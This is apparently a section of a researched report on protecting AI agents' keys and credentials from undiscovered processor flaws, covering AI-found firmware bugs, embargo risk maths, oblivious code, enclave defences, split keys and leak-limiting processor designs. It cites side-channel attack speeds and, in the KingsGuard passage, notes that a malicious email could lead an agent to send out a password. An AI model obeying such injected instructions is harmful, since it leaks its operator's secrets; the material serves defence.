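There is less evidence that leading AI models can find new hardware flaws. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, an article by Arteris, which sells components for chip designs, said in mid-2026 that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found a flaw like Spectre, or any flaw in a computer's start-up firmware. The claim about firmware was soon out of date. According to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*, Google and Anthropic independently used AI to find an 18-year-old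 flaw in EDK II, start-up code that many server manufacturers use. The flaw could let an attacker run code before the operating system loads. A fix exists, but each manufacturer has to adapt it to its own machines, and not all had done so.

If two companies can find the same flaw independently, an attacker might find it too. Suppose someone outside the embargo would find the flaw at a constant average rate of *λ* times per year. The probability that they find it during an embargo of *T* years is 1 − e^(−*λT*). For an embargo of 247 days and a rate of 0.1, this is 6.5%. If automation raises the rate to 1, the probability rises to 49%. Shortening the embargo to about 25 days would bring it back to 6.5%.

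Automated discovery therefore probably shortens the time before anyone finds a flaw. It doesn't by itself shorten the embargo, and could lengthen it if vendors receive more reports than they can handle. Kovacs notes that some fixes for the November flaws were still pending or unavailable.

Vendors would benefit most from using tools like *DejaVuzz* (2025) before they sell a processor. *DejaVuzz* generates test programs and tracks how secret data moves through the processor's internal registers. Vendors can do this more easily than outsiders because they have the complete design.

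### Code that hides its memory accesses

One way to reduce the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet is to write programs whose steps and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Vendors usually advise this, and AMD's *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025) repeats the advice.

*Making Your Program Oblivious* (Alam and Chen, 2023) explains the main techniques. When an ordinary program would choose between two calculations, the protected program does both and keeps the result it needs. To look up one entry in a table of 1,024, it can read all 1,024. Oblivious RAM is more efficient because it keeps moving the data around, so the number of accesses grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Doubling the table to 2,048 entries doubles the work of a full scan but adds only about a tenth to the work of oblivious RAM.

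These techniques can stop attacks that observe caches or memory pages, including unpublished ones, but not attacks such as Foreshadow, which read the data directly. They also take expertise and make programs slower. Compilers can do some of the conversion automatically, but Alam and Chen describe most of these compilers as experimental. Rewriting an agent's operating system and all its libraries with these techniques is unrealistic, so they are best suited to the small part of the software that handles cryptographic keys.

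### Machines and cores without strangers

Many attacks require the attacker to share hardware with the victim. Randal explains that attacks on the first-level cache work only from the same core, while attacks on the last-level cache can work from another core. Renting whole cores therefore protects against some attacks by other customers, and renting the whole machine protects against more.

The cost of keeping other customers off a server depends on how much of the server a company needs. A company whose agents fill 100 servers may pay little extra, but one with a single agent that needs a tenth of a server would have to rent ten times the capacity it uses.

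Dedicated machines don't protect against the provider, whose hypervisor still runs on them. Switching off hyper-threading, or AMD's equivalent, can help, and would have protected an operator from StackWarp even before researchers discovered it. But this can reduce performance considerably, and it would not have stopped Fabricked or ÆPIC Leak.

### Enclaves that notice interruptions

AEX-Notify, an extension to Intel's SGX, makes single-stepping harder by letting an enclave run a short routine whenever it resumes after an interruption. The routine loads the memory that the next instruction needs, so that instruction finishes quickly and the attacker has too little time to interrupt the enclave again after exactly one instruction.

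AEX-Notify doesn't depend on which secret the attacker wants or which flaw they plan to use. But the enclave's software has to support it, and every interruption takes some extra time to handle. It also doesn't help if the attacker never lets the enclave resume, as in SGAxe, or reads the enclave's memory while it is idle. Confidential virtual machines need a different mechanism, and TDXdown bypassed the one in Intel's TDX.

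### A key split across three vendors

An owner can also divide a key among machines with processors from different vendors, so that a flaw in one vendor's processors isn't enough to steal the key. In a two-of-three split, an attacker needs two of the shares to reconstruct the key and learns nothing about it from one.

Suppose the key is 42. Real keys are much larger, but the method is the same. The owner picks a random number, here 15, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times. If a result is 97 or more, the owner subtracts 97 until it is smaller.

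| Machine | Share |
|---|---|
| 1. Intel processor | 42 + 15 = 57 |
| 2. AMD processor | 42 + 30 = 72 |
| 3. Arm processor | 42 + 45 = 87 |

An attacker who steals the shares from the Intel and AMD machines can calculate the random number, 72 − 57 = 15, and then the key, 57 − 15 = 42. An attacker who has only the share 57 learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 96 is still possible with a suitable random number.

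If one machine combined the shares to use the key, an attacker could steal the key from that machine. Threshold signatures avoid this. Two machines each calculate part of a signature from their own share, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature, so neither machine ever obtains the key.

Suppose each vendor's processors have a 10% chance of containing an unknown flaw that an attacker can exploit, and that these chances are independent. A key on one machine then has a 10% risk of theft, while the risk for a split key is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

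Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all three vendors. The risk for the key on one machine rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%. The risk for the split key rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%, most of which comes from the shared flaw. Splitting the key now reduces the risk by about half instead of almost three-quarters.

| Flaw | Shares at risk | Can the attacker obtain the key? |
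|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD | No |
| TDX migration flaw | Intel | No |
| Fabricked and the TDX migration flaw together | Intel and AMD | Yes |
| TEE.fail, with equipment on both machines | Intel and AMD | Yes |
| The same exploitable bug in the software on all three machines | All three | Yes |

Processors from different vendors sometimes share a flaw. Kovacs reports that Branch Target Reuse affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the known attacks do not target TEEs. The owner should therefore vary the operators and buildings as well as the processors, and where possible the software.

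The owner can also replace the shares regularly without changing the key, so that an attacker has to steal two shares from the same period. With a new random number of 20, the shares become 62, 82 and 5 (102 − 97). If an attacker stole Intel's old share, 57, and later steals AMD's new one, 82, the same calculation gives 57 − (82 − 57) = 32, which is the wrong key.

This protection requires three machines and takes extra time for each signature. It also doesn't work for a password that a website expects to receive in full. An attacker who controls the agent could still request false signatures, as with any key kept away from the agent.

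### Secrets that expire

The short credential leases used for suspension also help against unknown flaws. At SgxPectre's speed of 6.6 seconds per byte, stealing a 32-byte credential would take about 211 seconds, so a credential that lasted three minutes would expire before the attacker had all of it. At ÆPIC Leak's speed of about 335 bytes per second, the same theft would take about a tenth of a second.

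Short credential lifetimes work better against an attacker who had access to the agent's memory only once than against one who can keep reading it and steal each new credential as it arrives. A credential copied in January that expired the same day can't be used in March, even if nobody has discovered the flaw by then.

### Hardware that limits leaks

New processors could limit what any speculative instruction can reveal, rather than blocking known attacks one at a time. *Citadel* (Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor that does this for enclaves by separating their use of caches and other hidden state from that of other programs. The main remaining difficulty is the memory that an enclave must share with the operating system for input and output.

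By default, Citadel doesn't let the enclave access shared memory speculatively. A wrongly predicted instruction can still read a secret, but it can't leave a trace of the secret in shared memory for the attacker to find. To gain speed, programmers can allow some speculation in short pieces of code that they have checked with an analysis tool.

Drean and colleagues built a two-core RISC-V prototype on a reconfigurable chip. It ran Linux and three protected programs, including a cryptographic library and a machine-learning service, with less than 5% slowdown. The researchers used a Spectre attack to read an enclave's memory on an unprotected version, but couldn't make the attack work on the final design.

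Citadel does not hide how long a program takes, which can also depend on a secret. Switching speculation off completely would help programs written to take constant time, but it increased the running time of the cryptographic library by 882%. The researchers consider these timing attacks a lower risk because they are slow. They cite one that extracts 15 bits per hour. At that rate, extracting a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours, so replacing keys every few hours would be a useful addition.

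*KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) addresses leaks caused by bugs in the enclave's software and by hardware that enclaves share with other programs. Its processor marks secret data and everything the program calculates from it. It lets marked data leave the enclave only after the program has followed an approved sequence of steps, for example by encrypting the data first. If a bug makes the program skip a step, the processor replaces the data with zeros. It also prevents other programs from reading marked data in shared registers.

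This protection doesn't depend on knowing the particular bug, but it has limits for AI agents. If a malicious email causes an agent to send a password through its normal output, the program may still follow an approved sequence, so the processor would let the password through.

KingsGuard was 5.69% slower than the unmodified processor and needed 10.8% more circuitry. It was tested on a reconfigurable chip and in a simulator. It does not stop timing attacks by itself, so it was also combined with an existing cache defence. Like Citadel, it requires new processors.
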